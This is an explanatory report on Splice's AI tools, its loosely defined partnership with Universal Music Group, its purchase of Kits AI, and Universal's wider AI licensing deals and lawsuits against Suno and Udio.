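# Splice's partnership with Universal Music Group and its purchase of Kits AI

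## Who are Splice and Universal Music Group, and where does AI enter their business?

Splice is a New York company that sells musicians subscriptions to a library of short recorded sounds. Universal Music Group is the world's largest record company. On 18 December 2025, Universal Music Group (2025) announced that the two companies would jointly explore AI tools for musicians. On 21 January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice acquires AI-powered voice production platform Kits AI* (2026), Splice announced that it had bought Kits AI, whose software converts, clones and generates singing voices.

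### Samples, plug-ins and licences

Most producers now make songs on a computer in a digital audio workstation (DAW), a program for recording, arranging and mixing music. Ableton Live and Pro Tools are two common DAWs. The screen shows a timeline with the parts of the song, such as drums, bass and vocals, stacked as separate tracks.

Some of those parts are performances the producer records with a microphone. Others are samples, which are short recorded sounds, such as a drum loop or a sung phrase, made to be reused in new music. The producer drags the sample onto the timeline, changes its pitch or speed, cuts it up, and layers other sounds over it.

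A virtual instrument is software that plays sampled or synthesised notes, which the producer plays on a keyboard or draws in with a mouse. The DAW stores these notes as MIDI, a format that records which key was pressed, when and how hard, but contains no sound. The producer can therefore correct one wrong note or switch a piano melody to a choir sound, which is much harder with a finished audio loop. Virtual instruments and effects such as reverb usually come as plug-ins, small programs that run inside the DAW.

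Sampling began as the reuse of other people's released records. Doing that legally usually requires permission, called clearance, which can be slow and expensive to get. Sample libraries avoid this problem because their makers record the sounds for reuse and include a licence with each download.

Splice subscribers pay a monthly fee and receive a fixed number of credits, which they use to download sounds. Listening is free. Laxcity, a British producer, made a pack of sounds that Splice offered to its subscribers, and Justin Bieber's producers used a sample from it in "Running Over", released in February 2020. The singer Asher Monroe then accused Bieber of stealing the melody from "Synergy", a song Monroe released in 2019. The melody came from Laxcity's pack, and any subscriber could have used it.

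Splice's samples are royalty-free, meaning that users owe no further payment when they release music containing them. According to Splice's licensing FAQ, the licence is non-exclusive, so any number of songs may contain the same sample, and it remains valid after the subscription ends. Users own the new recording but not the sample in it. They may sell the finished song or place it in a film or game without crediting the sample's maker.

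Splice's *Terms of Use* (2014), in the version of 29 September 2025, prohibit subscribers from reselling a sample on its own or in a new pack, re-recording it, or using its maker's name or picture without written permission. They also prohibit subscribers from training an AI model on it.

Splice's samples are royalty-free for the user, but Splice still pays the people who make them. It paid them $15 million in 2020, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice closes $55m Series D funding round led by Goldman Sachs* (2021).

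### Splice's growth and the purchase of Spitfire Audio

Steve Martocci and the sound engineer Matt Aimonetti founded Splice in 2013. Its first product let musicians store DAW projects online and work on them together; the company closed that service in 2023. Splice opened its sample library, Splice Sounds, in 2015. According to Splice's *The future of Music Creation Is here*, the library appealed to producers because they could take one sound without buying the whole pack. Splice also let musicians pay for expensive plug-ins in monthly instalments until they owned them.

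In February 2021 Splice raised $55 million in a round led by Goldman Sachs. The round valued the company at nearly $500 million, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Music Business Worldwide. Outlets still cite that valuation, but it is almost six years old and a poor guide to what Splice is worth now.

Kakul Srivastava, then an executive at Adobe, joined the board at the same time. She became chief executive on 24 May 2022, and Martocci became executive chairman, according to Splice's announcement. She had previously worked at GitHub and Flickr and was new to the music business.

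Published figures for the size of Splice's catalogue are not fully consistent. Splice's own history gives more than 2 million sounds by 2018, but Resident Advisor (2023) gave more than 1.9 million in June 2023. Music Business Worldwide's *Splice launches AI tools that compensate sample creators* (2026) gave more than 3 million in April 2026, and Synthtopia's *Splice Create Combines A Full DAW With Integrated Sound Library* (2026) gave the same figure in November.

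Splice's user figures need care because the sources describe the people they count differently. In February 2021, Splice's *Want To Make A Hit Record From Your Bedroom?* quoted an investor's count of 4 million users. In August 2023, Radio X's *Splice's AI tool doesn't go the push button route for song creation* reported 8.1 million "subscribers", with prices starting at $12.99 a month. By April 2025, Spitfire Audio's *Supercharging creativity* cited over 10 million producers and creators.

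Very few of these people pay. Sources told the Financial Times in April 2025 that Splice had about 600,000 paying subscribers and more than $100 million in yearly revenue, figures repeated in Music Business Worldwide's *Splice acquires Spitfire Audio for a reported $50m*. The two figures are consistent, since 600,000 people paying $12.99 a month would bring in about $94 million a year. At that price, 8.1 million subscribers would bring in well over $1 billion, so the 2023 figure almost certainly counts registered accounts. Subscribers and other users downloaded nearly 350 million samples in 2024, or roughly a million a day.

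The Financial Times figures came out when Splice announced that it had bought Spitfire Audio, a British maker of virtual instruments. KVR Audio's *Splice acquires Spitfire Audio* (2025) dates the announcement to 28 April 2025. The companies did not disclose the price, but a person familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that it was about $50 million. Paul Thomson and Christian Henson started Spitfire in 2007, and film composers knew it for detailed recordings of orchestras and unusual instruments, including libraries made with Hans Zimmer and the BBC Symphony Orchestra. Music Week's *Music creation platform Splice acquires Spitfire Audio* described the deal as Splice's entry into the plug-in business. Spitfire kept its chief executive, Olivier Robert-Murphy, who now reported to Srivastava.

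Splice INSTRUMENT followed on 2 October 2025. It is a virtual instrument that runs as a plug-in in the producer's DAW, and Splice presented it as the successor to LABS, Spitfire's existing plug-in. According to Music Business Worldwide's *After buying Spitfire Audio in reported $50m deal*, it launched with more than 1,200 presets, or ready-made sounds. Hundreds were free, and the full set cost $12.99 a month. One preset uses recordings of Philip Glass's baby grand piano, made in his Manhattan home.

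The presets are "multi-sampled", which means that engineers record many separate notes, often at several levels of loudness, and the software plays the recording that best fits the key and the force of the player's touch. INSTRUMENT also has a slider that blends layers of samples. None of this requires AI, but the agreement with Universal lists "AI-powered virtual instruments" among the things to explore, and by then Splice had a product that could hold them.

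### AI that finds sounds

Splice had used machine learning for six years before either deal, mainly to help people search. Tags such as "funk" or "120 beats per minute" are of limited help in a library of millions of samples. Similar Sounds, a feature released in 2019, compares the audio itself. When a user picks a sample, the feature returns others that sound similar from anywhere in the catalogue, whatever their tags (Splice, 2022). Splice has not published the details, but systems of this kind usually turn each recording into a list of numbers describing its sound and then look for the closest lists.

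Resemblance is the easier problem. A producer with a good bass line seldom wants another bass line; they want drums that suit it. Splice described in June 2023 how its engineers had taken up the question of what makes two sounds work well together. The result was a mobile app of 2022 called CoSo, which became Create in 2023. In Resident Advisor's account the user chooses one of 12 genres, and Create picks four loops from the library and tunes them to the same key and tempo. The user then swaps loops or adds more, up to eight, and can send the result to Ableton Live. Splice trained the system on its own catalogue. (In November 2026 Splice gave the name Splice Create to a full DAW, which is a different product.)

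Search with Sound brought the same kind of matching to other companies' DAWs, beginning with PreSonus's Studio One Pro 7 in 2024. In the Ableton Live version, a producer highlights a passage they have already made and gets up to 50 compatible samples, according to Splice's *How to use Search with Sound in Ableton Live 12.3*.

All of these tools return existing recordings made by people. This kept the business simple, because users still downloaded an identifiable sample under the usual licence. Splice said that 40% of its users had adopted its AI tools by April 2025.

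Srivastava defended this approach in public while leaving some room to change it. In a 2023 interview carried by Radio X, she said that offering AI-generated samples was "not a focus for us right now". In MusicRadar's *It's harder to put creators in the centre* (2024), she said Splice was working on generative AI to build better tools, not to generate a library of samples. Splice's *Responsible AI Principles* (2025), published in May, commit the company to training only on sounds it has the rights to use. Splice moved into generation in April 2026 with a tool that makes new versions of existing samples.

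### What Universal owns

Universal Music Group lists its businesses as recorded music, music publishing, merchandising and audiovisual content. The first two matter here because a recorded song usually carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody, harmony and words, and the other covers the recording of a particular performance of it. Songwriters generally place their compositions with a publisher, and performers place their recordings with a label. Universal runs both kinds of company, but it does not always hold both rights in the same song.

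A producer who samples two seconds of a hit record generally needs permission from both the owner of the recording and the owner of the composition. A producer who instead hires a singer to perform the same melody needs permission only from the composition's owner.

Both rights apply when a developer trains a music model, because the model learns from large numbers of recordings, its training data, which the developer has to copy. In the United States, some developers have argued that this copying is fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows copying without permission. Record companies reject that argument, and Universal took its objection to court. Dynamoi's *UMG and Splice Partner to Build Licensed AI Instruments* (2025), a music-marketing firm's article that dates the Splice agreement a day late, reports that Universal spent much of 2024 and 2025 in litigation against AI start-ups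 that had no licence.

A developer who expects to win that argument may still want a contract. Copyright exceptions do not require a label to hand over any material, including the separate vocal and instrument tracks behind a finished record, which are far more useful than the mixed song for some kinds of training. The exceptions also do not give a company the right to sell a product under a star's name.

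Bloomberg's *Universal Partners With Nvidia on AI Music Creation, Discovery* (2026) described record labels as trying to profit from AI while managing the risk to their catalogues. A licence can help with both, which gives Universal its own reason to sign. Splice was an easy partner because it already trained on its own library, and in June 2024 both companies had signed the "Principles for Music Creation with AI", a public statement in favour of AI that supports human musicians without replacing them.

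### Song generators and production tools

Much of the argument about AI in music concerns services that produce whole songs. Wang's *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* describes Suno, the best-known example, as a popular prompt-based service. The user types a description and gets back a finished song, with tune, singing, accompaniment and mix. Srivastava calls this "push button" creativity and told MusicRadar that it replaces the creative workflow.

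A production tool supplies or alters one part of a song. It might find a drum loop, play a piano line or change the voice on a vocal track, but the producer still has to make the song. Some production tools generate sound. Kits AI, for instance, can produce singing from text, but somebody must still fit that vocal to a track. A production tool can also take instructions in words. The DAW that Splice released in November 2026 accepts written and spoken commands, and Synthtopia's examples are routine tasks such as grouping the drum tracks or applying an effect.

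The two kinds of product can also need different training data. A model that writes complete songs has to learn from complete songs, and the obvious source is released music, much of which belongs to Universal and its competitors. A model that handles only voices or drum loops can learn from isolated recordings, which a company like Splice can commission from musicians and license directly. This makes permission easier to get, though developers may still train on recordings without it.

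Splice also has a commercial reason to prefer production tools. It sells samples, and someone who gets a finished song from a single prompt doesn't need to buy any.

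## What did Splice and Universal agree, and how does it compare with Universal's other AI deals?

Universal Music Group issued the press release from Santa Monica on 18 December 2025. The January dates come from trade outlets that picked it up after the holidays, such as the Nashville magazine MusicRow, which published *UMG & Splice To Collaborate* on 2 January (Hollabaugh, 2026). Universal and Splice promised to explore AI tools together, but they had not announced one a year later.

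### What the companies announced

Splice and Universal agreed to collaborate on "joint exploration" of AI tools for musicians, and said they were "building a roadmap" for commercial ones. The wording is cautious, so in December 2025 they were still working out what to make, though the word "commercial" shows that they meant to sell the results.

The companies named two kinds of product, one of which is AI-powered virtual instruments. Splice INSTRUMENT, released two months earlier, plays back recordings of real notes. An AI instrument might instead generate notes that nobody recorded, or change its sound in response to a written description, but the companies did not say what they had in mind.

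The other is tools that let Universal's artists "bring their own sounds into Splice's AI workflows". This could mean that a singer loads her own recordings into Splice's software, alters them, and keeps the result for herself. Or it could mean that every Splice subscriber can use an artist's sounds, much as Philip Glass's piano became a preset. Offering the sounds to subscribers would be a much bigger business and would need more permissions. A label usually owns the recordings an artist makes under contract, and the contract usually restricts the artist from recording for anyone else. In that case Splice would need Universal's consent as well as the artist's, which is a good reason for an agreement with the label.

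Universal's artists are also "expected to play a crucial role in guiding the product development process", though this wording does not give them a right to that role. The companies named no artists and did not say whether an artist could block a product.

Universal Music Group and Splice did not disclose a price, the length of the agreement or a release date for any product. They did not say whether either could make similar agreements with competitors. Most importantly, they announced no licence for Splice to train models on Universal's recordings or compositions. MusicRadar's *Splice partners with UMG on the development of AI-powered tools* said at the time that details were scarce, and Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Splice team up to collaborate* added background on Splice but no further terms.

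Splice probably did not have a catalogue licence from Universal in December 2025, although a contract can contain terms that a press release omits. Universal had announced a catalogue licence for another AI company, Udio, only seven weeks earlier, and a similar licence for Splice would have been the main news.

When Splice launched new AI tools in April 2026, Music Business Worldwide mentioned the Universal partnership as background. By early December 2026, no further details of the deal had become public, and there was no sign of a joint product, a published roadmap or a list of participating artists. The work may still be under way, since companies often develop software for more than a year before showing it.

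### The "Principles for Music Creation with AI"

Srivastava thanked Universal in the press release for its "continued support", and the companies pointed to one earlier link between them, Splice's support for the "Principles for Music Creation with AI". Universal and Roland, the Japanese maker of synthesisers and drum machines, introduced the principles in March 2024. On 24 June 2024 they announced the support of more than fifty companies, associations and institutions, including Splice, according to Roland's *Music Industry Unites to Protect the Rights of Musicians* (2024).

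There are seven principles, and most of them begin with "We believe". Some are statements about music in general, for instance that it is central to humanity and inseparable from it. Another holds that AI will amplify human creativity if people apply it "sustainably". Only three come close to telling a company how to behave:

- Human-created works "must be respected and protected".
- Transparency is essential to trustworthy AI.
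- Companies must seek out and respect the views of artists, songwriters and other creators.

Signatories to these principles commit to very little. The principles include nothing about consent, payment or licences. A developer could train on released songs without permission, argue that fair use allows it, and still claim to respect human-created works. The transparency principle does not require anyone to publish a list of training data. Roland spoke of "clear guidelines" and the need for strong internal governance, but announced no audits or penalty for breaking the principles.

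Splice's own AI principles of May 2025 are firmer than the 2024 document, because in them Splice promises to train only on sounds it has the rights to use. The 2024 document is better evidence of which companies wanted to align themselves with Universal than of how any of them builds a model.

### Universal's lawsuits against Suno and Udio

On 24 June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued the rival song generators Suno and Udio, accusing both start-ups of copying their recordings to train AI models. The law firm Manatt observed in *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* that the major record companies had acted together, which film and television companies largely had not.

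Universal's case against Udio lasted sixteen months. The settlement was announced on the evening of 29 October 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Udio agreed to a "compensatory legal settlement" and took licences for Universal's recordings and its publishing catalogue (Universal Music Group, 2025). Sony did not settle, and in June 2026 a New York judge refused to let it add about 30,000 recordings to its original case. Sony therefore filed a second suit over 30,117 recordings on 20 July, as Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reported.

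Universal and Sony are still in litigation with Suno, and their licensing talks with the company have stalled, according to Music Business Worldwide. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and gave it a licence.

The labels' dispute with Suno has also grown. Their original complaint listed 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not say what it had trained on. During discovery, when each side hands over evidence, the labels got access to Suno's training data and found tens of thousands more. On 18 August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV in Massachusetts refused to add 61,026 works to the case and suggested a separate one. Universal and Sony filed it on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports.

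The number of recordings matters because US law lets a copyright owner claim at least $750 in damages for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The maximum is $84 million for 560 recordings and about $9 billion for 60,202. The press has used the $9 billion figure since Complete Music Update's *Damages in major label lawsuit against Suno could top $9 billion* (2026). The minimum for the same 60,202 recordings is about $45 million.

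In its answer of 20 October, Suno admitted that it took training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program, and that it trained its models on millions of recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno argues that the training was fair use. It also alleges copyright misuse, a doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a copyright if the owner has used it to control more than the law allows.

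Courts weigh several factors in a fair use case, including harm to the market for the original work. A generated song seldom replaces one particular recording, so the labels argue that large numbers of AI songs take listeners and income from human-made music as a whole, a theory called market dilution. They cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its new daily uploads in July 2026.

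The labels also challenge how Suno obtained the audio. YouTube protects its streams with a "rolling cipher", code meant to stop people saving the files. Universal and Sony say that Suno bypassed it, and US law prohibits breaking a technical lock on copyrighted work, whatever the copier does with the work afterwards. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests that these "stream-ripping" claims, which the labels added to the first case in August, could make the fair use defence easier to defeat. Whether the cipher is the kind of lock the law protects is in dispute.

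No decisive ruling came in summer 2026, although Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) had expected one when it was published that June. Under the schedule Judge Saylor set on 30 October, the motions that could decide the first case are due on 22 June 2027. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno also asked the judge on 30 October to pause the second case until he has ruled on summary judgment (a decision without a trial) in the first.

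Meanwhile, Suno has tried to move to licensed music. In September 2026 it launched its v6 models in partnership with Warner, BMG and Believe and said it would retire the older ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026). Universal and Sony object to v6 too. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 on licensed music, its own work and its users' creations, and that the labels consider this an indirect reuse of unlicensed music. Suno's users made their earlier songs with models trained on the labels' recordings, so v6 may retain something of those recordings. Suno rejects the accusation. If the labels win on this point, a developer will have to show where its training data came from as well as who licensed it.

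Universal's lawsuits and licensing deals reinforce each other. A developer facing a claim for billions of dollars has a strong reason to buy a licence. Each licence also gives Universal evidence it can use in court that a market for training rights exists and that training without paying harms that market. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, describes such agreements as a way to turn AI companies from lawsuit targets into paying customers. Universal's lawsuits also extend beyond music generators, and its publishing arm has been suing Anthropic over songs since 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

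Universal had no such dispute with Splice, which may be one reason their agreement is so loose. A settlement has to deal with past copying and future payments, but two companies on good terms can announce a plan and work out the details later.

### Licences for fans and tools for musicians

Most of the products Universal has licensed are for fans. One is Udio's app Starstruck, which lets users remix, cover and rework songs by artists who have agreed to take part. Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* reports that rights holders receive a royalty each time a fan makes something, and that Udio is aiming at everyday fans rather than professional producers.

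Udio's app, Starstruck, will be a "walled garden", meaning that what users make stays inside it. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, argues in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* that most artists and rights holders need this control before they will feel comfortable with the technology. Complete Music Update seemed to doubt the demand for the original plan, which was to let people customise and stream music in a protected environment, adding, "Should anyone want to do that, of course." Udio planned to launch the app in 2026, but no launch had been reported by early December.

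It will compete with Spotify, which agreed with Universal in May 2026 to let Premium subscribers make AI covers and remixes for an extra fee. Spotify has more than 290 million paying subscribers.

Hook's app, which opened in September 2024, lets people apply remix effects and mashups to short clips for social media. It does not generate new songs. Under the licence of 19 August 2026, rights holders can set permissions for each song and each feature, so an artist could presumably allow a change of speed but forbid a mashup. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Partners with AI-Powered Remix App Hook* (2026) says the agreement followed two years of technical work and more than 30 campaigns with individual artists.

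Universal's agreement with ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic speech, covers products for both fans and musicians. The first will be a platform for remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences" using music from participating artists. A feature that imitates a singer may also need the singer's permission under laws that protect voices. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) reported in September that the platform had no name or release date. Under the agreement, the companies will also "jointly develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters", according to ElevenLabs (2026).

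That promise overlaps with the one Universal made with Splice. The three companies are not necessarily rivals here, since Splice has its own partnership with ElevenLabs, as Music Business Worldwide's *Splice partners with ElevenLabs to power AI music creation tools* reported in May 2026. Universal also has other partners for AI tools for musicians, at least one of which came before Splice. On 30 October 2025, the day after the Udio settlement, Universal announced an alliance with Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, to develop professional music creation tools.

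Universal's agreements with Klay and Nvidia are harder to classify. Klay is a start-up building an interactive listening service, and ArtistDirect lists it with Nvidia and Spotify among Universal's licensees. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies use. In January 2026, Bloomberg described Nvidia's partnership with Universal as covering both music creation and discovery, so it seems to serve listeners as well as musicians. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Ecosystem Expands* (2026) calls the partnership a joint venture, meaning a business the two companies share, but ArtistDirect also describes it as a licensing deal, which is more plausible.

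The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Unclear" means that public reports do not settle the point.

| Partner and date | Intended user | Universal's catalogue licensed? | Do artists opt in? | Does a product exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udio, October 2025 | Fans | Yes, recordings and compositions | Yes | Starstruck announced, no launch found |
| Stability AI, October 2025 | Professional musicians | Unclear | Unclear | None found |
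| Splice, December 2025 | Musicians | No licence announced | Artists may bring their own sounds; no terms published | None found |
| Nvidia, January 2026 | Listeners and musicians | Yes, according to ArtistDirect | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hook, August 2026 | Fans | Yes | Permissions set by song and feature | Yes, the existing Hook app |
| ElevenLabs, September 2026 | Fans; artists and songwriters for the joint tools | Yes, for the fan platform | Yes, for the fan platform | In development |
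| Klay, date unclear | Listeners | Yes, according to ArtistDirect | Unclear | Unclear |

The fan products have firmer terms than the tools for musicians because a fan app's operator can count every remix, pay for each one and keep the files inside the app. A production tool is useless unless the producer can export the sound, put it in a song and sell the song. Splice's usual licence is also royalty-free, so if a Splice tool had been trained on Universal's hits, Universal would have had to accept one advance payment, or a share of Splice's subscriptions, for music that might later compete with its own releases. Using sounds that artists choose to contribute avoids much of this problem, which may be why the December announcement mentions artists' sounds but not Universal's catalogue.

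### Who benefits from the licences?

Universal argues that people will use AI to make and alter music anyway, so artists are better off with a product that pays them and lets them refuse. A label can have unlicensed fan remixes removed from social media, but it earns nothing by doing so, while a licensed app turns remixing into income. Lucian Grainge, Universal's chief executive, said in the ElevenLabs announcement that responsible AI could "unlock new revenue opportunities for the creative community". Angelo adds that labels are betting that fans who have played with the technology will find it less mysterious.

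The companies make a similar case for the Splice agreement, although there is less in it to examine. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, called it an alliance to align "innovation and ethicality". Srivastava said that Splice had built AI tools "designed to fairly compensate creators and keep them in control", referring to the payments Splice makes to the people behind its samples. In *Guilt-free AI?*, a MusicRadar feature, McEvoy (2026) asks what music AI companies mean by "ethical" and how customers can tell whom to trust. Splice and Universal do not yet have any joint terms that a customer could check.

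Some musicians doubt that the money will reach them. The American Federation of Musicians, a union that represents instrumentalists, has sued Universal and Warner over the proceeds of their AI settlements, as Tech Times reported in June 2026. Universal said in October 2025 that its artists would benefit from both parts of the Udio agreement, and Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reported that the settlement and the new licences would both compensate them. It is still unclear how much artists will get, and whether "artists" includes the session musicians who played on the records.

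Settlement money is especially hard to divide. Starstruck can record which song a fan remixed and pay its owners, but Udio's settlement pays for past copying, and nobody can say how much one song out of millions contributed to a model. Universal could share the money equally among recordings, in proportion to streams, or only among the works named in the lawsuit, and each method would favour different people. Session musicians have a weak position under all of them because they usually receive a session fee and own no part of the recording.

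"Opt-in" also may not mean that everyone concerned has agreed, because a single track may involve a star, several songwriters, a producer and a dozen players. Universal refers to participating artists and songwriters, which leaves out most of the others. Artists may also opt in to one use and not another. For example, an artist might keep a song out of a remix app while the model underneath is still trained on it. Udio's new platform will use models trained on "authorized and licensed" music, and a label that owns a recording may be able to authorise training without asking the performer, depending on the recording contract. Many of those contracts predate generative AI.

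Other artists' representatives object to the song generators themselves. On 23 February 2026, three months after Warner licensed Suno, a coalition of them published an open letter titled "Say No to Suno". Universal is still suing Suno, so it is closer to their position than Warner is, at least on that company.

Independent labels have less bargaining power than Universal. A small label cannot threaten a developer with a claim over 60,000 recordings, so it may have to accept whatever terms the majors negotiate, or be left out. Some companies outside the three majors have been included. Suno's v6 partners include BMG and Believe, and executives of the music publisher Kobalt joined Udio in presenting Starstruck. But these are all large companies with catalogues worth a developer's time, and their agreements don't guarantee that a label with fifty recordings will get one.

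The Splice agreement has stayed out of this dispute because, as far as is publicly known, it has no licence income to share. That would change if a Universal artist's voice or guitar became part of a Splice product. Splice could pay the artist directly, as it does with other sample makers. If it paid through Universal instead, the label might keep some or all of the money until the artist had paid off an advance, which is money a label lends against future royalties. The companies have not said how the artist would be paid.

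## What did Splice buy when it acquired Kits AI?

Splice bought Kits AI on 21 January 2026, five weeks after the Universal agreement. The purchase included a working browser-based service for changing and generating singing voices, the models behind it and a library of licensed voices. The brothers Evan and Kyle Dhillon, who co-founded Kits AI, joined Splice with their team.

### Price and stated reasons

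Neither company disclosed a price. Music Business Worldwide and We Rave You's *Splice acquires AI vocal tool Kits AI* (2026) both reported the sale without one. PrivSource's *Splice Acquires Kits AI* (2026), an entry in a database of company sales, classes the deal as a buyout and also lists no price. No estimate had leaked to the press by early December 2026, although one had for Spitfire Audio.

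The companies also did not disclose what happens to Kits AI's agreements with singers. The voice library's value to Splice depends on whether those agreements let a new owner use the voices in its own products.

Srivastava said Splice had wanted a team that shared its "creator-first values" and its commitment to paying artists. She singled out two of Kits AI's models. One does zero-shot voice cloning, which imitates a new voice from a short recording, and the other generates singing from text. She said Kits AI trained both on "fully-licensed data". Splice said the technology, which is certified by Fairly Trained, would help it release "trusted AI tools at scale". Evan Dhillon said his team could now continue its work with a company committed to "artist-centered innovation".

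These statements explain why Splice might prefer Kits AI to another vocal company, but they reveal much less about why it wanted to own one.

### Arpeggi Labs and the blockchain registry

According to press reports, Kits AI was founded in 2021. The company was then called Arpeggi Labs and did quite different work. Since 2016, when he graduated in computer science from Princeton, Kyle Dhillon had been working on a program that generated hip-hop beats. His brother Evan and their childhood friend James Pastan later helped him turn the hobby into a business. Splice's announcement named only the brothers.

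Arpeggi Labs set out to spare musicians the work of clearing samples, which the founders thought stopped people from building on one another's music. Their alternative was a library in which anyone could reuse any sound and the original maker always got credit.

The credit depended on a blockchain, a public ledger whose entries no single company can quietly change. A musician wrote a song in Arpeggi's browser-based DAW and then "minted" it, or registered it on the blockchain as a digital token. According to Dummy's *Make a song and mint it as an NFT for free instantly*, minting published a record of who had made the song and added the song and its loops to the open library. When another user minted a new song that used one of those loops, the registry, called the Audio Relationship Protocol, linked the new song to the old loop so anyone could trace where the sound had come from.

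Paul Veradittakit, an investor in Arpeggi, claimed in his VeradiVerdict newsletter *Blockchain Music Creation* that the technology ensured everyone who worked on a song was recognised and paid. The claim about payment was premature. The founders had built a way to give credit, but in Arpeggi Labs' *A Year in Review* (2022) they were still "exploring a royalty splits system".

In September 2022 the company announced that it had raised $5.1 million in a seed round, its first substantial investment. The cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a16z crypto, led the round, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Blockchain music making startup Arpeggi Labs raises $5.1m from a16z crypto*. Many of the other investors came from the music business, including the musicians Steve Aoki, 3LAU and Wyclef Jean, the songwriter and producer Louis Bell, and Palm Tree Crew, a firm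 associated with the DJ Kygo. ROSTR, a music-industry jobs site, later listed two rounds led by Andreessen Horowitz but gave no amount for the second.

Few musicians used the registry. In its first year, Arpeggi attracted about 5,100 artists, who minted 4,373 songs, an average of less than one each. These numbers may have led the Dhillons to change direction, though they have not said so publicly. Their next product passed 100,000 users in about a month.

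### The launch of Kits

Arpeggi Labs opened the test version of Kits in the summer of 2023. Kits AI's *AI Voice Platform Kits.AI Beta Now Live* (2023) is dated 30 June, while Sound on Sound's *Kits.AI voice generation technology* dates the launch to July. AI imitations of Drake were in the news at the time, and the first feature Kits AI listed was "Transform your voice into your favorite artists".

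The company offered this with the artists' permission. A singer could publish a voice model on Kits, and users could sing in that voice for their own amusement. To release the result commercially, a user had to submit the song for the singer's approval. The artists who joined were far less famous than Drake. The first was TK, a singer-songwriter and producer, followed by others such as Reo Cragun and Sophia Galaté.

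Kits AI claims to have been the first platform to offer licensed artist voice models. It may have been the first to offer models of many artists, but Holly Herndon and Grimes had already helped develop tools for sharing their own voices. Rock Paper Scissors' *AI voice platform Kits.AI hits 1m ‘voice transformations’* (2023) reports that Evan Dhillon credited Grimes with the inspiration and said that not all artists had the resources to do the same.

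Producers and vocalists turned out to be better customers than the fans. Dhillon (2024), in *100 Years of Audio*, recalled an influx of people with "wildly different use cases", which made it hard to know whom the company was building for. Producers and vocalists, however, kept telling the company that Kits saved them time and money. Some producers used a clone of a singer's voice to work on a song while the singer was on tour. Some singers who had lost the ability to sing used Kits to restore the voice they had when they were young. By the time Splice acquired it, Kits AI was selling mostly to the kind of person who already bought samples.

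### How many people use Kits?

All of the published user figures come from the company.

| Date | Users | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 100,000 | 80,000 custom voices, 1 million conversions | Rock Paper Scissors |
| By September 2024 | Over 4 million | 750,000 custom voices, 20 million conversions | ROSTR |
| October 2024 | 5 million | 50,000 customers, 100 years of audio processed | Dhillon |
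| January 2026 | Over 7 million | More than 80 million minutes of vocals processed | Music Business Worldwide |

Eighty million minutes among 7 million users is about 11 minutes each over the whole life of the service, less than the 15 minutes of conversion the free plan allows. A working producer can easily use several hours, so the typical user must have used far less than the average, and most of the 7 million probably tried Kits once or twice and left.

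Based on the October 2024 figures, about 1% of Kits AI's users appear to have paid, if the 50,000 customers and the 5 million creators cover the same period. The share paying at any one time may have been lower, because "customers" could include everyone who had ever paid. About 6% of Splice's users were subscribers in April 2025, some 600,000 out of more than 10 million.

Growth also seems to have slowed. Kits processed a hundred years of audio, or about 53 million minutes, in its first 16 months, an average of some 3.3 million minutes a month. Over the next 15 months it added about 27 million, or 1.8 million a month. New users fell from roughly 310,000 a month to 135,000. These are estimates from rounded figures, but rounding alone is unlikely to explain a drop of nearly half in monthly audio. The company may, however, have counted "user audio" in 2024 more broadly than "vocals" in 2026.

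The counters on Kits AI's website don't settle this because they were probably out of date. In April 2026, Kits AI's *Plans & Pricing* showed 6 million users in one place and over 5 million in another, both below the 7 million the company had claimed in January. It also showed "500,000+" hours of audio, or 30 million minutes, which Kits had passed well before October 2024.

### Products and prices

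The main product is singing voice conversion, which changes who seems to be singing but keeps the words, melody and timing of the original performance. A producer can sing a rough vocal and convert it to a voice from a royalty-free library. The library had more than 50 singing voices in 2024, according to Kits AI (2024), and more than 100 by October 2026, according to Toolradar's *Kits AI* (2026), a software comparison page. Users can also blend two voices into a new one, or hum a tune and convert it to the sound of an instrument.

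Kits offers two ways to clone a voice. Instant cloning needs about 30 seconds of singing, and the company recommends it for demos and backing vocals. Professional cloning needs at least ten minutes and gives a more faithful result.

The team released much of the rest in 2025, according to Kits AI's posted updates. In April it added instant cloning, in June a tool that cleans up poor recordings, in July a pitch editor, and in August generative vocals. Kits also has tools that many other companies sell, such as a vocal remover and a stem splitter, which separates a finished song into its parts.

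In April 2026, three months after the sale, Kits AI listed four plans:

- The free plan includes 15 minutes of conversion but no downloads, so users can hear their results and cannot take them away.
- Starter costs $10 a month. It has unlimited conversion, 15 minutes of downloads, instant cloning and room for two custom voices.
- Producer, at $30, raises the downloads to 60 minutes and adds professional cloning and unlimited custom voices.
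- Professional costs $60 and has unlimited downloads, subject to fair use.

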